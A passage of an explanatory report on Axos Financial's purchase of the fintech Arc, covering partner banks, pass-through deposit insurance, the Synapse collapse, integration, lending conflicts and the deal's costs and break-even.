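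For now, the bank in that position would usually be Fifth Third, Arc's partner bank. Axos's bank would replace it only for accounts that move to Axos.

A second person's approval would catch some of an agent's errors, but only if that person checks the right details. Suppose an agent copies the wrong account number from an invoice and the second administrator looks only at the supplier's name and the amount. Article 4A generally allows the recipient's bank to rely on the account number alone, so the money could go to a stranger even though the name on the payment is correct.

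## Why does a financial software company need a bank behind it?

A fintech without a bank charter has to rely on a partner bank, and it gets only part of what its customers' money earns. Arc reached its partner bank through another company, Stripe. Such chains usually work, but in 2024 an intermediary called Synapse collapsed and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money, although none of their banks had failed. Joining a bank shortens the chain and lets the combined group keep the deposit spread. It also brings capital requirements and supervision, and it doesn't raise the deposit insurance limit.

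### Following a dollar through Arc

Suppose a client wires $10,000 to a startup with an Arc business account. The startup sees the money in Arc's app, but Arc never holds it. Stripe Payments Company, a licensed money transmitter, provides the account, and the $10,000 goes to Fifth Third Bank, a large bank in Cincinnati. Fifth Third's software platform, Newline, connects the bank to Stripe, according to the bank's *Stripe Selects Fifth Third to Power Embedded Financial Services*. When the startup pays a bill, its instruction goes from Arc's app to Stripe and on to Fifth Third, which sends the money.

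Arc's legal terms of April 16, Arc's *General Disclosures* (2026), name a partner for nearly every financial service it offers:

| Service | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Business account | Stripe Payments Company |
| Holding the account's money | Fifth Third Bank |
| Debit cards | Celtic Bank issues them, and Stripe services them |
| Investment advice for the Arc Treasury account | Arc Advisory, a registered investment adviser |
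| Brokerage for the Arc Treasury account | Atomic Brokerage |
| Custody of investments, and the cash sweep | Pershing, part of the bank BNY Mellon |

Fifth Third holds the money in the business accounts "for the benefit of" the users, in the words of Stripe's *Treasury for platforms messaging*. Such accounts are typically pooled, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Update*. One bank account contains many customers' money, which the fintech manages but doesn't own. A ledger keeps a running record of how much belongs to each customer.

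For example, three startups might own $4 million, $3.5 million and $2.5 million of a $10 million pool. If one of them pays $100,000 to another, the pool still contains $10 million and only the ledger changes. If the ledger is wrong, the bank can't tell from its own balance how much each startup owns.

Before Arc used Fifth Third, its customers' money was at Evolve Bank & Trust, the bank named on an older Arc page, *Earn 4.00% APY*. Arc switched after Stripe added Fifth Third in July 2024, and Stripe says the move took eight weeks. Arc's January 2025 terms, *General Disclosures* (2025), still listed "legacy" accounts at Evolve. Either some customers were slow to move or Arc was slow to update its terms. The April 2026 terms no longer mention Evolve.

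### How deposit insurance reaches the customer

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at banks but doesn't cover fintechs such as Arc or Stripe. A fintech's customers can still be insured if the bank holding their pooled money fails. Under pass-through insurance, the FDIC treats each customer as if they had deposited their share directly.

FDIC's *Pass-Through Deposit Insurance Coverage*, a guide to the rules, sets three conditions:

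- The customer, and not the company that opened the account, must own the money.
- The bank's records must show that the account holder is acting for others.
- Someone in the chain must keep records, in the usual course of business, that identify each customer and the amount each one owns.

If any condition isn't met, the FDIC treats the whole pool as the account holder's own money. For example, a $10 million pool with $250,000 from each of 40 startups is fully insured if the arrangement meets the conditions. Otherwise, the insurance covers $250,000 in total, or $6,250 for each startup if they share it equally.

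The FDIC checks the conditions only when a bank fails, so no fintech can guarantee coverage beforehand. This is why Stripe lets its clients describe accounts as "eligible" for pass-through insurance but not as "FDIC insured". Fifth Third Bank's *FDIC and Fiduciary Account Holders with Beneficial Owners* warns that even insured customers could be paid late if the bank lacks details of who owns the money.

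The ownership condition can fail if a fintech promises its customers more interest than the bank pays. If the bank pays 2% and the fintech promises 3%, the fintech has taken on a debt of its own, and the FDIC would regard the deposit as the fintech's. A fintech may safely pass on less interest than the bank pays and keep the rest as a fee.

Arc's terms mention a "yield paid by Arc" on balances in the Stripe accounts, although Stripe tells its clients not to call such payments yield or interest. That wording doesn't show that the insurance would fail, because the FDIC would look at the underlying agreements. But a customer can't tell from Arc's app whether the insurance would apply.

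### Insuring $5 million

The FDIC insures up to $250,000 at each bank, so a startup needs 20 banks to insure $5 million in full, assuming it has no other deposits at any of them. If it already keeps $100,000 in its own account at one of them, the FDIC adds the two balances together, and $100,000 of the $350,000 is uninsured.

Arc's present service would not insure all of the startup's $5 million. The sweep in its Treasury account covers up to $2.5 million by spreading the money across ten banks. The business account covers another $250,000 at Fifth Third, if Fifth Third isn't also one of the ten. That brings the total to $2.75 million and leaves $2.25 million uninsured, which the startup could put into Treasury bills.

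Arc used to offer more coverage. An older promotion, *Access These Puzzle-Only Perks*, advertised up to $5.25 million, which would take 21 banks. Arc's January 2025 terms still listed two sweep programmes, each covering up to $2.5 million, with the second taking over once the first was full, but the April 2026 terms list only one. Under Arc's terms, customers are also responsible for checking for overlapping deposits, and money on its way to or from the sweep banks is generally not insured.

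### The collapse of Synapse

Synapse did for other fintechs roughly what Stripe does for Arc. Its software connected apps such as Yotta, Juno and Arc's larger rival Mercury to partner banks, and its ledger recorded who owned the money.

One of those banks was Evolve, which had worked with Synapse since 2017. According to the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, both companies knew by September 2023 that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Each has publicly blamed the other.

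Synapse made its system more complicated in 2023, when it began offering customers more deposit insurance by spreading their money over AMG National Trust and other banks. Evolve still handled card payments and incoming transfers, while another bank, Lineage, sent outgoing transfers. Synapse was responsible for tracking each customer's money across all the banks.

If a customer with $1,000 at AMG spends $200 with a debit card and Evolve pays the shop, Synapse has to deduct $200 from the customer's balance and move $200 from AMG to Evolve. If Synapse misses the transfer, Evolve is $200 short and AMG has $200 too much, but the total is right and the banks can settle the difference. If it misses the deduction, the customer still sees $1,000, but the banks together have only $800 for that customer.

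Synapse's banks turned out to have too little money in total, so misplaced transfers between them can't be the whole explanation.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024. TabaPay, a payments company, had agreed to buy its assets for $9.7 million but pulled out in less than three weeks, Banking Dive reported. The sale had depended on Synapse and Evolve settling their dispute and filling the gap, which they could not do. On May 11, Evolve lost access to the Synapse dashboard that showed customers' balances. Evolve then froze the accounts, and Lineage did the same. Customers couldn't use their cards, pay bills or receive their wages.

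More than 100,000 people were locked out of about $265 million. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) describes one of them, David Schulzinger, who had put around $53,000 into Yotta during a family health emergency. The banks started paying people back within weeks, but some customers waited more than eight months.

The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, as trustee on May 24, the day Synapse dismissed its last employees. In June, she reported that the banks had $180 million of the $265 million, a shortfall of $85 million, according to NBC Los Angeles. Later estimates of the shortfall ranged from $60 million to $95 million. McWilliams had no budget to trace the missing money, as PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reported, so no one knows why it is missing.

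Deposit insurance paid nothing, because it covers only bank failures. By contrast, when regulators closed United Fidelity Bank in Indiana in November 2026, First Citizens agreed to take over "substantially all" of its deposits, according to PYMNTS's *First Citizens Acquires Collapsed Lender United Fidelity Bank* (2026). The FDIC has a well-rehearsed procedure for failed banks, but no agency had one for a failed software company with an unreliable ledger.

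Arc's customers also had money at Evolve in early 2024, but through Stripe, and there is no report that the freeze affected them. Stripe brought in Fifth Third two months later. Lombardo told Stripe that "brand safety and stability" mattered to Arc, mentioning the bank failures of 2023 but not Synapse.

### Compensation and new rules

The CFPB sued Synapse in August 2025, although the company had no money left, to gain access to the Civil Penalty Fund, which holds fines from other companies and can compensate victims in unrelated cases. The court's final judgment, dated September 12, 2025, included a $1 penalty because, according to Fintech Business Weekly, the law required a penalty before the CFPB could use the fund.

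On November 28, 2025, the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 for Synapse's victims, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*. The CFPB had cited a shortfall of $60 million to $90 million, so this would cover 51% to 77% of the missing money. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* reported that the partner banks had already paid out what they believed they owed. As of August 2026, the CFPB's *Payments to harmed consumers by case* did not list Synapse among the payouts under way.

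The fund compensates consumers, so businesses that used apps connected to Synapse probably can't claim from it. Arc's customers are companies and would probably have been left out if the same thing had happened to them.

The Atlanta Fed's *Fintechs Chains of Relationships and Interlocking Accountability* (2024) notes that the Federal Reserve had cited one of Synapse's banks for weak risk management and anti-money-laundering controls, and that the FDIC had cited another for poor oversight of its fintech partners. The three federal bank regulators, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, also asked the public for information about such partnerships in their *Request for Information on Bank-Fintech Arrangements* (2024).

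The FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), the most direct response, proposed making banks keep better records of who owns the money in pooled accounts used for payments. With such records, a bank could pay customers even if the intermediary's ledger disappeared. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the proposal would not make these records a condition of pass-through insurance. One FDIC director thought parts of it were heavy-handed. The FDIC does not appear to have issued a final rule.

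### What a bank changes

The largest financial gain is the deposit spread. Suppose a startup keeps $1 million in an account that pays it 2%, and the partner bank pays 3% for the money. Of the $30,000 the bank pays each year, the startup gets $20,000, and the intermediary might get $4,000 and the fintech $6,000. If the bank lends the money at Axos's average yield of 7.4%, it collects $74,000 and keeps $44,000. A group that owned both the bank and the fintech, and needed no intermediary, would keep $54,000, which is $48,000 more than the fintech earns alone. The real gain would be smaller because the group would also bear the loan losses and the costs of running a bank.

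A bank can also open an account directly in the customer's name. The bank's own ledger then records what it owes, and the customer's insurance no longer depends on the pass-through conditions. The Synapse case offers some evidence that this matters. Some of Synapse's users had demand deposit accounts (ordinary checking accounts), which the trustee treated separately from the pooled ones. The trustee's August 2024 report, published by the trustee's law firm, Cravath (2024), found no reported shortfall in the demand deposit accounts. Lombardo lists these accounts first among the products Arc could offer under Axos, though customers' money would have to move to Axos first.

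Many customers may not notice the improvement. Ryan (2026) reported in *The 'FDIC illusion'* that consumers trust nonbank payment companies as much as banks, even though the nonbanks offer weaker protection. Startups may have become more careful after Silicon Valley Bank failed. According to Lombardo, the average time between signing up and depositing money halved after Arc moved to Fifth Third, which suggests that new customers cared which bank was behind the app.

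Payments are another reason to want a bank, because a fintech without one has to work to its partner's timetable. Evolve required wires to go out by 4 p.m. Eastern time, while Fifth Third allows until 5 p.m., according to Stripe's *Integrate with Fifth Third Bank*. Stripe also reviews each new customer and can refuse to support it. A fintech owned by a bank can set payment deadlines and approve customers within its own group, subject to the law and the hours of the payment systems.

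But a charter alone doesn't guarantee access to those systems. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a chartered bank in Wyoming. The Federal Reserve approved a limited account for that bank in March 2026, but the account still wasn't running by July, according to PYMNTS's *Kraken Cracked the Fed’s Vault. It Still Can’t Spend* (2026). Axos already has a working bank, so Arc avoids this wait.

Finally, a bank can lend out its deposits, whereas Arc had to borrow the money for its early advances.

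### What stays the same

The insurance limit applies to Axos too, so a startup that moved its $5 million there would still need 19 other banks to insure all of it. Axos could arrange this through a network in which banks swap customers' deposits, so that each customer gets more insurance and each bank keeps as much money as it started with. That would be better for Axos than sending the cash away, but the startup would again rely on someone else's records of where its money is.

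Owning a bank doesn't prevent technical failures either. In September 2026, a cyber incident took a Wyoming bank offline for a week (Pape, 2026, *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident*). Seven of its eight offices were open, but its website was down and it had capped debit card use at $1,000 a day. Deposit insurance doesn't compensate customers for such a failure, or for fraud. An Arc customer with an account at Axos could suffer a similar outage but, unlike Synapse's customers, would have a regulated bank that clearly owed them the money and had its own record of how much.

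### What a charter costs

One cost of being a bank is capital. Axos has over $3 billion of capital and almost $30 billion of assets, according to Lombardo's post, or about 10 cents of capital for each dollar of assets. At that ratio, a bank that added $1 billion of assets would need another $100 million of capital, over three times the equity Arc had announced raising.

Regulators normally require a new bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its assets for its first three years. Arc's $31 million would have supported less than $400 million of assets, even if Arc had spent none of it on staff or software. Some fintechs have sought their own bank charters, but Arc was unprofitable and would have had to raise much more money first.

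Supervision takes time and restricts a bank's choices, and it also costs money. On June 24, 2026, for example, Lineage, one of Synapse's former banks, accepted an FDIC order without admitting or denying unsafe practices. The order requires Lineage to write a three-year business plan and a budget to improve its earnings, deal with problem loans, keep to a capital plan and report its progress every quarter. Lineage also needs the FDIC's written consent before it pays a dividend, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). A healthy bank faces far lighter demands, but a software company without a charter would never receive such an order.

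### The case for staying with partner banks

Arc's history is a fairly good argument for partner banks. Lombardo estimated that changing banks would have taken a year if Arc had been connected to its bank directly. Through Stripe it took eight weeks, and Arc said it lost no customers. Customers didn't have to sign new agreements or prove their identity again. These claims come from Stripe's marketing, and the leftover accounts at Evolve suggest that the switch was less complete than it sounds. Still, Arc got its customers out of a troubled bank fairly quickly, which a fintech can't easily do if that bank owns it.

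A partner bank can also be larger than any bank that would buy the fintech. Stripe's story describes Arc as the only fintech of its type with money at a top-20 US national bank. Axos is much smaller than Fifth Third, so Arc would lose that selling point if it moved to Axos.

Bank ownership may also create a conflict of interest. A bank earns more if customers leave their cash on deposit, so customers may reasonably wonder whether a fintech it owns will recommend Treasury bills or another bank's account when those pay more, as an independent fintech can.

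The main weakness of the partner model is that the bank can decide to end the partnership. In September 2026 Lineage renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust and turned to community banking, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026). A fintech can protect itself by using several banks, which also lets it offer more deposit insurance. But each extra bank adds another set of records that has to match the ledger, and Synapse failed to keep them matched.

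Partner banks are probably the better choice for a fintech that mainly sells software and whose customers keep little cash with it, because there is little deposit spread to gain. Joining a bank makes more sense as balances grow. Arc never published its deposits, so the spread it was missing is hard to estimate. But it was losing money on a business that depended heavily on customers' cash, and it could not afford the capital to become a bank itself.

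## What is Axos using Arc for, and what changes for Arc's customers?

Axos bought Arc mainly to keep small companies that outgrow its basic business account but don't need its full treasury service. It also wanted Arc's AI, software and engineers. Axos has to connect Arc to its own systems before it can use most of this, and its October 2026 results gave no sign that it had done so. Arc told its customers that nothing would change at first. But Arc's debt marketplace now belongs to a group that also makes loans, which creates a conflict of interest.

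### Companies that fit neither account

On the July 30 results call, Garrabrants said that Axos serves businesses in two ways and that many small companies fall between them. The source is StatementDog's machine-made transcript, *Axos Financial, Inc. (AX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. It wrongly attributes one analyst's question to Derrick Walsh, Axos's chief financial officer, so its wording may also be inexact.

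Axos developed its small-business account from its consumer account. It added checks and debit cards, but the account still works much like a personal one. Even so, Axos opens thousands of small-business accounts a month.

Larger companies use Axos's treasury management platform. Garrabrants said it offers nearly everything the biggest US banks do, and that some large companies use Axos as their main bank. But setup is long for each new client and includes deciding every employee's entitlements, so it is a lot of work for a firm with a handful of staff.

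The firms in between tell Axos why they are leaving. In Garrabrants's example, a business now has three employees and wants a debit card for each. The owner also wants them to be able to write checks without having access to everything in the account, and wants more protection against fraud. Some firms also want to manage expenses as they could with Ramp, a fintech that issues company cards and tracks what employees spend.

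Suppose this business has $40,000 in its account. With a consumer-style account, the owner must either make every payment or share a login that gives access to all $40,000. Entitlements would let the owner give each employee a card with a $500 limit and require approval for any bill over $2,000.

Checks need another control, because an employee with a checkbook can write one for any amount. Garrabrants mentioned positive pay, in which the company sends the bank a list of the checks it has issued, with their numbers and amounts. The bank checks the list when each check comes in and asks the company about any mismatch. If an employee writes a check for $300 and someone alters it to $3,000, the bank will notice. It will also notice a check that an employee wrote in secret, as long as the owner prepares the list.

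Arc already offers second approvals for large payments and cards with individual limits. Garrabrants first compared Arc's service to a light version of treasury management, then said it was the full service, though without some features of Axos's largest platform. It is unclear whether positive pay is one of the missing features.

This is the most convincing of Axos's reasons for the deal, since an executive has little to gain from telling investors that customers leave because a product is too basic. The original announcement was more flattering to Axos. Bacudo reported that the target was small businesses that Axos thought traditional banks had underserved, but Garrabrants said on the call that Axos itself had underserved them. Garrabrants did not say how many clients leave or how much money they take with them.

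Competition may make the problem more urgent. Garrabrants says some branch-based banks now offer small businesses a high-interest savings account alongside their checking account, something these banks rarely did before.

However, Arc was not designed for most of Axos's small-business clients. During National Small Business Week, Axos publicised that it held $1.0 billion of small-business deposits, according to Webull, a brokerage. Axos has "tens of thousands" of these clients, so their average balance is probably between $10,000 and $50,000. A startup with $5 million holds as much as 100 to 500 average clients combined.

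A firm with $40,000 has little use for Arc's tools for insuring and investing millions, and its whole balance is normally insured already. Cards, approvals and bill payments are more useful to it, but Arc developed these for software startups. Axos has yet to find out how well they suit a dental practice or a builder.

### AI, software and engineers

Reosti (2026) presented the deal as a technology purchase in *Axos to buy San Francisco fintech and its AI technology*. Axos lacked AI that its clients could use. Its own AI work had been internal, and Walsh credited AI tools with part of the company's recent savings.

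Garrabrants told analysts that Arc had worked out how to make AI useful to small businesses, and that Axos needed to start thinking about doing the same for consumers and larger companies. There is little public evidence for the claim about small businesses, since Arc has not published accuracy figures for Archie. Expanding to other customers is more of a hope, and a consumer version would need different data because Archie relies on a company's accounting software, which households don't have.

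The advantage may not last long either. Arc already lets customers connect general AI agents to their accounts, and a rival bank could do the same without building an assistant. Axos's best opportunity is probably to give Archie direct access to its own account records, which are more up to date than a company's books.

Another reason is that Axos owns the platform behind its consumer accounts, but suppliers own the one behind its commercial accounts. On the consumer side, Axos can study why people call for help and then automate the process that caused the trouble. Garrabrants said the group had increased its deposits more than sevenfold while adding hardly anyone to its consumer deposit operations. Axos can't freely make such changes to the commercial platform.

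That comparison probably overstates what Arc can do for Axos. A savings account with one owner needs much less service than a business account with several users. Axos also recently moved its commercial clients to a new supplier's platform, which it is unlikely to abandon soon. Arc relies on suppliers too, for its accounts, brokerage and custody. Axos bought Arc's customer interface, along with its approval rules and links to accounting software.

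Still, ownership is likely to help most there, because that is where customers get confused and ask for help. Axos could also reuse services it has built for consumers. For example, it is introducing cryptocurrency payments for consumers, and Garrabrants suggested that businesses could eventually get the same service through Arc.

Axos's last reason for buying Arc was its staff. Axos had vacancies for the kind of people Arc employed, including someone to build AI for clients, and the purchase filled some of them immediately. Garrabrants said Axos would have hired many such people anyway. If so, Axos would later have incurred part of the $1 million a month that Arc adds to its running costs even without the purchase.

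Garrabrants also said that software is now much quicker to build, which puts more pressure on the people who decide what to build. This makes Arc's product staff more valuable, but it weakens the case for buying Arc's software, since Axos could write its own more quickly. Axos keeps the benefit of the team only if its members stay, and Muir, who ran Arc for its first four years, had already left to run F2.

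### Connecting Arc to Axos

Axos has to connect the two companies' systems before it can do much else. To run on Axos, Arc's app has to switch from Stripe to Axos's APIs, which let one program give instructions to another. Opening an account, checking a customer's identity, showing a balance, issuing a card and sending a wire may each need separate work.

Small faults in these connections can be expensive. Suppose a startup sends a $10,000 wire and Axos's system carries it out, but the confirmation never reaches Arc's app. If the app records the wire as failed and sends the instruction again, the startup pays $20,000. The two systems need a way to detect repeated instructions, and engineers have to test it for each kind of payment.

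Arc's team believed the work would be relatively easy. Garrabrants wanted to confirm that before giving a date, and Axos had not set a timetable by the July call.

Axos also has to decide how the combined product will look. Garrabrants imagines a slider that lets a client switch from personal to business accounts, much as Uber's customers switch between rides and food. A business owner might find that convenient, but the owner's bookkeeper, who needs to see the business account, must not be able to see the owner's mortgage.

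The purchase of Jenius Bank's deposits is a poor guide to how long this will take, because with Arc the platform itself has to change. In the Jenius deal, Axos moved ordinary savings accounts onto its existing platform, following a routine it had used many times. Garrabrants said Axos lost almost no accounts and received hardly any complaints.

Once the connection works, Axos plans to offer Arc to its existing small-business clients. They should be the easiest to reach, because Axos already knows who they are and holds some of their money. But moving them to Arc doesn't by itself add deposits, so Axos gains only if they stay longer or bring in money from elsewhere. Garrabrants said these clients often use another bank for more sophisticated services. If the three-employee firm keeps $40,000 at Axos and $100,000 at the bank that gave it the cards it needed, Axos would like the firm to move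 the $100,000 over.

Axos's other task is to bring in the money that Arc's customers hold at other banks. This also depends on the connection, but Axos could do it before, during or after the offer to its existing clients.

Moving Arc's customers to Axos may be harder than Arc's last change of bank, when Stripe remained the intermediary and customers had no new paperwork. A move to Axos would probably remove Stripe, so Axos might have to check the customers itself and give them new account numbers. A startup would then have to send its new number to every client that pays it and update its payroll and tax payments. Axos could reduce the risk of missed payments by keeping the old accounts open for a few months.

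Cash that customers have put into Treasury bills is a separate problem because it isn't a deposit. Axos could try to attract it with a savings account that pays as much, but this would reduce the deposit spread. It could also leave the money invested and keep charging Arc's fee. Axos already keeps some clients' cash elsewhere. Axos Financial told analysts that it had placed about $475 million of its securities clients' deposits with partner banks as of the end of June.

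Garrabrants also hopes to use Arc to win early-stage startups as clients and to sell business accounts to consumers who own small companies. Businesses that finance equipment through Verdant, a lender Axos bought in 2025, could eventually log in to Arc to manage their contracts and open a deposit account with a click. Garrabrants does not expect this soon because an outside company services those contracts.

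### Progress by October 2026

Axos reported its next results on October 29. Quartr's *Axos Financial (AX) investor relations material* (2026), a short machine-written summary of the results and call, doesn't mention Arc. Garrabrants's statement about margins and loans in FinancialContent's *Axos Financial’s (NYSE:AX) Q3 2026 sales top estimates* (2026) doesn't mention it either. Management may still have discussed Arc on the call, because such a short summary omits most of what was said.

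You can't tell from Axos's total deposits whether money from Arc's customers arrived in the September quarter. Axos had $25.4 billion of deposits at the end of September, $0.8 billion more than in June. About $1.9 billion came from Capital One nine days before the quarter ended, so Axos's other deposits must have fallen by around $1.1 billion. Garrabrants had said in July that Axos might use Capital One's money to replace some of its more expensive institutional deposits, which probably explains much of the fall.

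Arc probably hadn't started moving its accounts to Axos by October, when Founderpath's review still named Stripe and Fifth Third as the companies behind them. Arc was also still advertising its own plans and yields. Founderpath relied partly on Arc's public pages, which could have been out of date, but Arc would have had good reason to advertise the move once it began.

Axos also had no urgent need for Arc's deposits. According to Quartr, management expected spare cash from the Capital One deal to reduce Axos's margin in the December quarter. Deposits from Arc would add to that cash until Axos found borrowers for it. Axos therefore has more reason to begin with the product for its existing clients, whose departures already cost it money.

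### What Arc promised

When the deal was announced, Lombardo published answers for each group that uses Arc. Most of them promised that nothing would change that day.

| Group | What Arc promised in July 2026 | What it did not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Same accounts, login, terms and support team, with notice "well in advance" of any changes | How much notice, or when money might move to Axos |
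| Companies with a loan through Arc | The loan continues on its current terms | What happens when it is due for renewal |
| Companies looking for a loan | Same team and process | Whether Axos may compete to make the loan |
| Lenders on the marketplace | Same relationship, and more companies to lend to over time | Whether Axos may see their offers |

Arc also told customers that their money would be held and managed as before. It promised more banking, lending, payment and AI services in the longer term, but gave no dates. It said it would start work on its plans after the deal closed and would announce new products as they became available.

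Customers may have to wait longer than these promises suggest. Lombardo assured them that they would keep the same team, but Garrabrants told investors that the team's first job was to adapt Arc for Axos's existing clients. Axos also wants to use Arc's technology for other consumer and commercial services, so engineers who used to work only for Arc's customers will have other work too. Some of it will also help Arc's customers, especially the connection to Axos's accounts, but a feature that only startups want could easily be delayed.

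Some customers would also need to recheck their deposit insurance if their money moved to Axos. A startup with $250,000 at Axos and another $250,000 in its Arc business account is normally fully insured now, but $250,000 would be uninsured after the move. Few of Arc's customers are likely to be in this position, but Axos can identify them and should warn them before it moves their money.

### A lender that owns a loan marketplace

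Before the sale, Arc earned a fee when a company took a loan from a lender on its marketplace, and had little reason to care which lender the company chose. Axos makes business loans itself, so it has a reason to prefer that companies borrow from Axos. Lombardo listed "comprehensive commercial lending" among the services Arc could offer under Axos, so Axos may well compete with the marketplace's other lenders.

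Suppose a startup wants to borrow $5 million. An outside lender offers 11% and Axos offers 11.5%, which would cost the startup $25,000 more a year. If the startup chooses the outside lender, Arc might earn a one-time fee of 1%, or $50,000. If it chooses Axos, the group collects $575,000 of interest in the first year. After paying $150,000 for the deposits that fund the loan, at 3%, the group has $425,000 left before loan losses and other costs.

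Arc could influence which lender a customer chooses without hiding the better offer, by putting Axos at the top of its list of suggested lenders or introducing the outside lender a week later.

Information is another source of conflict. Arc collects a borrower's accounts and bank data, and later the competing offers. If Axos's loan officers could see all this, they could wait for a rival to offer a strong company 11% and then offer 10.9%. That company would benefit, but the rivals would have done the work of assessing borrowers and would keep mainly the riskier ones. They would probably respond by charging more or leaving the marketplace, and later borrowers would have fewer offers.

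The marketplace could also hurt Axos's existing loan business. Garrabrants said Axos always has to watch for early repayment, and that some borrowers had threatened to leave for private credit firms (lenders that are not banks) because those firms would lend more against the same collateral. A marketplace makes such lenders easier to find, so Axos may hesitate to show the marketplace to its own borrowers, even though they could save money by using it.

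However, Axos may not want to make many of the loans that Arc's customers need. On the July call, Garrabrants said that Axos's rare losses had come from loans to single companies without a varied pool of assets or solid collateral behind them. Young software companies are usually borrowers of this kind. For most of them, Axos would probably do better to collect Arc's fee and let an outside lender take the risk.

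Verdant already does something similar by selling some of its loans to nonbank lenders, which lets it approve more customers than if it had to keep every loan. Arc's marketplace could likewise let small-business clients that Axos turns down seek loans from other lenders. Outside lenders would then get more business from the deal, as Lombardo told them they would.

Borrowers also have to consider where they will keep their cash. US law restricts banks from requiring borrowers to buy certain other products to get a loan, but it generally allows them to require a deposit account. Axos could therefore offer a startup a cheap loan only if it keeps its cash at Axos. The startup would need to compare what it saves on the loan with the interest it gives up on its cash. On a $5 million loan, a rate 0.5 percentage points lower saves $25,000 a year. If the startup has to move $2 million from Treasury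 bills paying 3.5% to an account paying 1%, it loses $50,000 a year in interest, leaving it $25,000 a year worse off overall.

Lombardo's assurances to borrowers and lenders covered continuity but not these conflicts. Axos could deal with most of them by keeping its loan officers away from marketplace data and making its own offer before it sees other lenders' offers. It could also pay Arc's staff the same whichever lender wins the loan, and remind borrowers that Axos owns the marketplace.

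Arc could check whether such rules were working by reviewing the loans Axos competed for. If Axos made the cheapest offer on 15 of 100 loans but won 40, borrowers might have had good reasons to choose it, such as faster approval or looser conditions, but Arc would need to rule out that it had steered them. Borrowers can't see those figures, but they can ask Arc for every offer lenders made them and get a quote directly from another lender.

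## What does Arc cost Axos, and what would it take to pay off?

Arc adds about $1 million a month to Axos's running costs, or $12 million a year, which Axos can easily afford. Covering that from deposits alone would take about $600 million in deposits at a 2% spread, and neither company has published how much Arc's customers hold. The purchase price isn't public either, but judging by Axos's later results, it was probably well under $100 million.

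### The price

A listed US company must report a completed purchase if the price, or the book value of what it bought, is more than 10% of its total assets, which would be $3.0 billion for Axos. It must also report buying a "significant" business, which can mean one that costs more than 20% of the buyer's market value, or about $1.1 billion for Axos. Below those levels, the test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the deal important, with no fixed threshold. Accounting rules likewise require details of an acquisition only if it is material.

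Axos has published the price of a small deal before. Axos Financial (2025) announced that it would pay $43.5 million for Verdant at closing, $4 million above book value, and up to $50 million more over four years if Verdant's return on equity exceeded 15%. But Verdant brought $1.2 billion of loans and leases, according to Quartr's *Axos Financial (AX) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), so it mattered more to investors than Arc does. Capital One's $5 billion purchase of Brex, which Reosti mentioned alongside the Arc deal, doesn't help much in estimating Arc's price because Brex was much bigger.

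Axos's accounts offer a better clue. If Axos paid $30 million in cash for Arc, for example, and Arc had $5 million in the bank and software worth $10 million, Axos would record the other $15 million as goodwill, the part of the price it can't assign to any particular asset. Tangible book value, a common measure of a bank's worth, excludes goodwill and acquired software, so it would fall by $25 million, or about 44 cents for each of Axos's 57 million shares.

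The deal closed after Axos's financial year ended on June 30, so the September quarter is the first that could show this effect. Tangible book value rose $1.72 a share, from $50.96 in June to $52.68 in September, according to FinancialContent. Axos earned $2.34 a share in the quarter after adjustments, which is 62 cents more than the rise, or about $35 million in total.

Arc probably explains only part of that $35 million. Axos also paid Capital One a premium for its retirement deposits, and share buybacks or changes in bond prices may have had an effect. In the three quarters before Axos bought Arc, tangible book value also grew more slowly than earnings, by an average of 27 cents a quarter.

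Still, the figures make a very high price unlikely. Paying $100 million in cash, mostly for software and goodwill, would have reduced tangible book value by about $1.75 a share. Axos would then have had to add almost $3.50 a share from everything else, far more than it earned. The price was more likely in the low tens of millions. It could have been higher if Axos paid in new shares, because the reduction per share would have been only about half as large.

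### The running cost

Walsh said on Axos Financial's July results call that Arc costs $1 million a month. Axos's non-interest expense in the June quarter was $205.9 million, or about $61.6 million a month without the $21 million legal charge. Arc therefore adds about 1.6% to that monthly expense.

If Arc brought in no revenue, $12 million of extra costs would reduce Axos's yearly net income by about $8.8 million, given the 26% to 27% tax rate Axos expects. That is 1.8% of the $490.4 million Axos earned in the year to June, or about 15 cents a share, compared with the earnings of $8.48 a share reported in Associated Press' *Axos Financial* (2026).

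Costs rose by much more than this in the September quarter. Axos's revenue of $395.1 million and efficiency ratio of 49.5% imply non-interest expense of about $195.6 million, which is $10.7 million more than in the June quarter excluding the legal charge. Axos owned Arc for just over ten weeks of the quarter, so at Walsh's rate Arc accounts for about $2.4 million of the increase. Without Arc's costs, the efficiency ratio would have been about 48.9%, still above the 48.6% analysts had expected.

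Walsh didn't break down the $1 million, but most of it is probably pay. It may also include amortisation, which spreads the cost of acquired software over its useful life. For example, $10 million of software amortised evenly over five years would add $2 million a year.

If the hires that Axos had planned anyway would have cost $3 million a year, for instance, the purchase really adds only $9 million.

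### The break-even

To cover Arc's yearly cost, Axos needs deposits equal to that cost divided by the deposit spread. At a 2% spread, for example, covering $12 million a year would take $600 million in deposits.

| Deposit spread | Deposits needed to cover $12 million a year | Share of Axos's deposits in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 billion | 4.7% |
| 2% | $600 million | 2.4% |
| 4.54% | $264 million | 1.0% |

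The last row uses Axos's entire net interest margin for the June quarter, which overstates Arc's contribution. Part of that margin compensates Axos for the risk that borrowers won't repay, and part comes from lending shareholders' money, on which Axos pays no interest.

Axos would also probably make most of the same loans without Arc, using money from elsewhere, so its gain from an Arc deposit is the difference in interest between the two sources. If an institutional client wants 4% interest and a startup accepts 2%, Axos saves $20,000 a year on each $1 million, whatever the loans earn.

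The type of deposit therefore matters a lot. If a startup keeps its payroll money in a checking account that pays no interest, Axos saves the full 4%, and $300 million of such deposits would cover Arc's costs.

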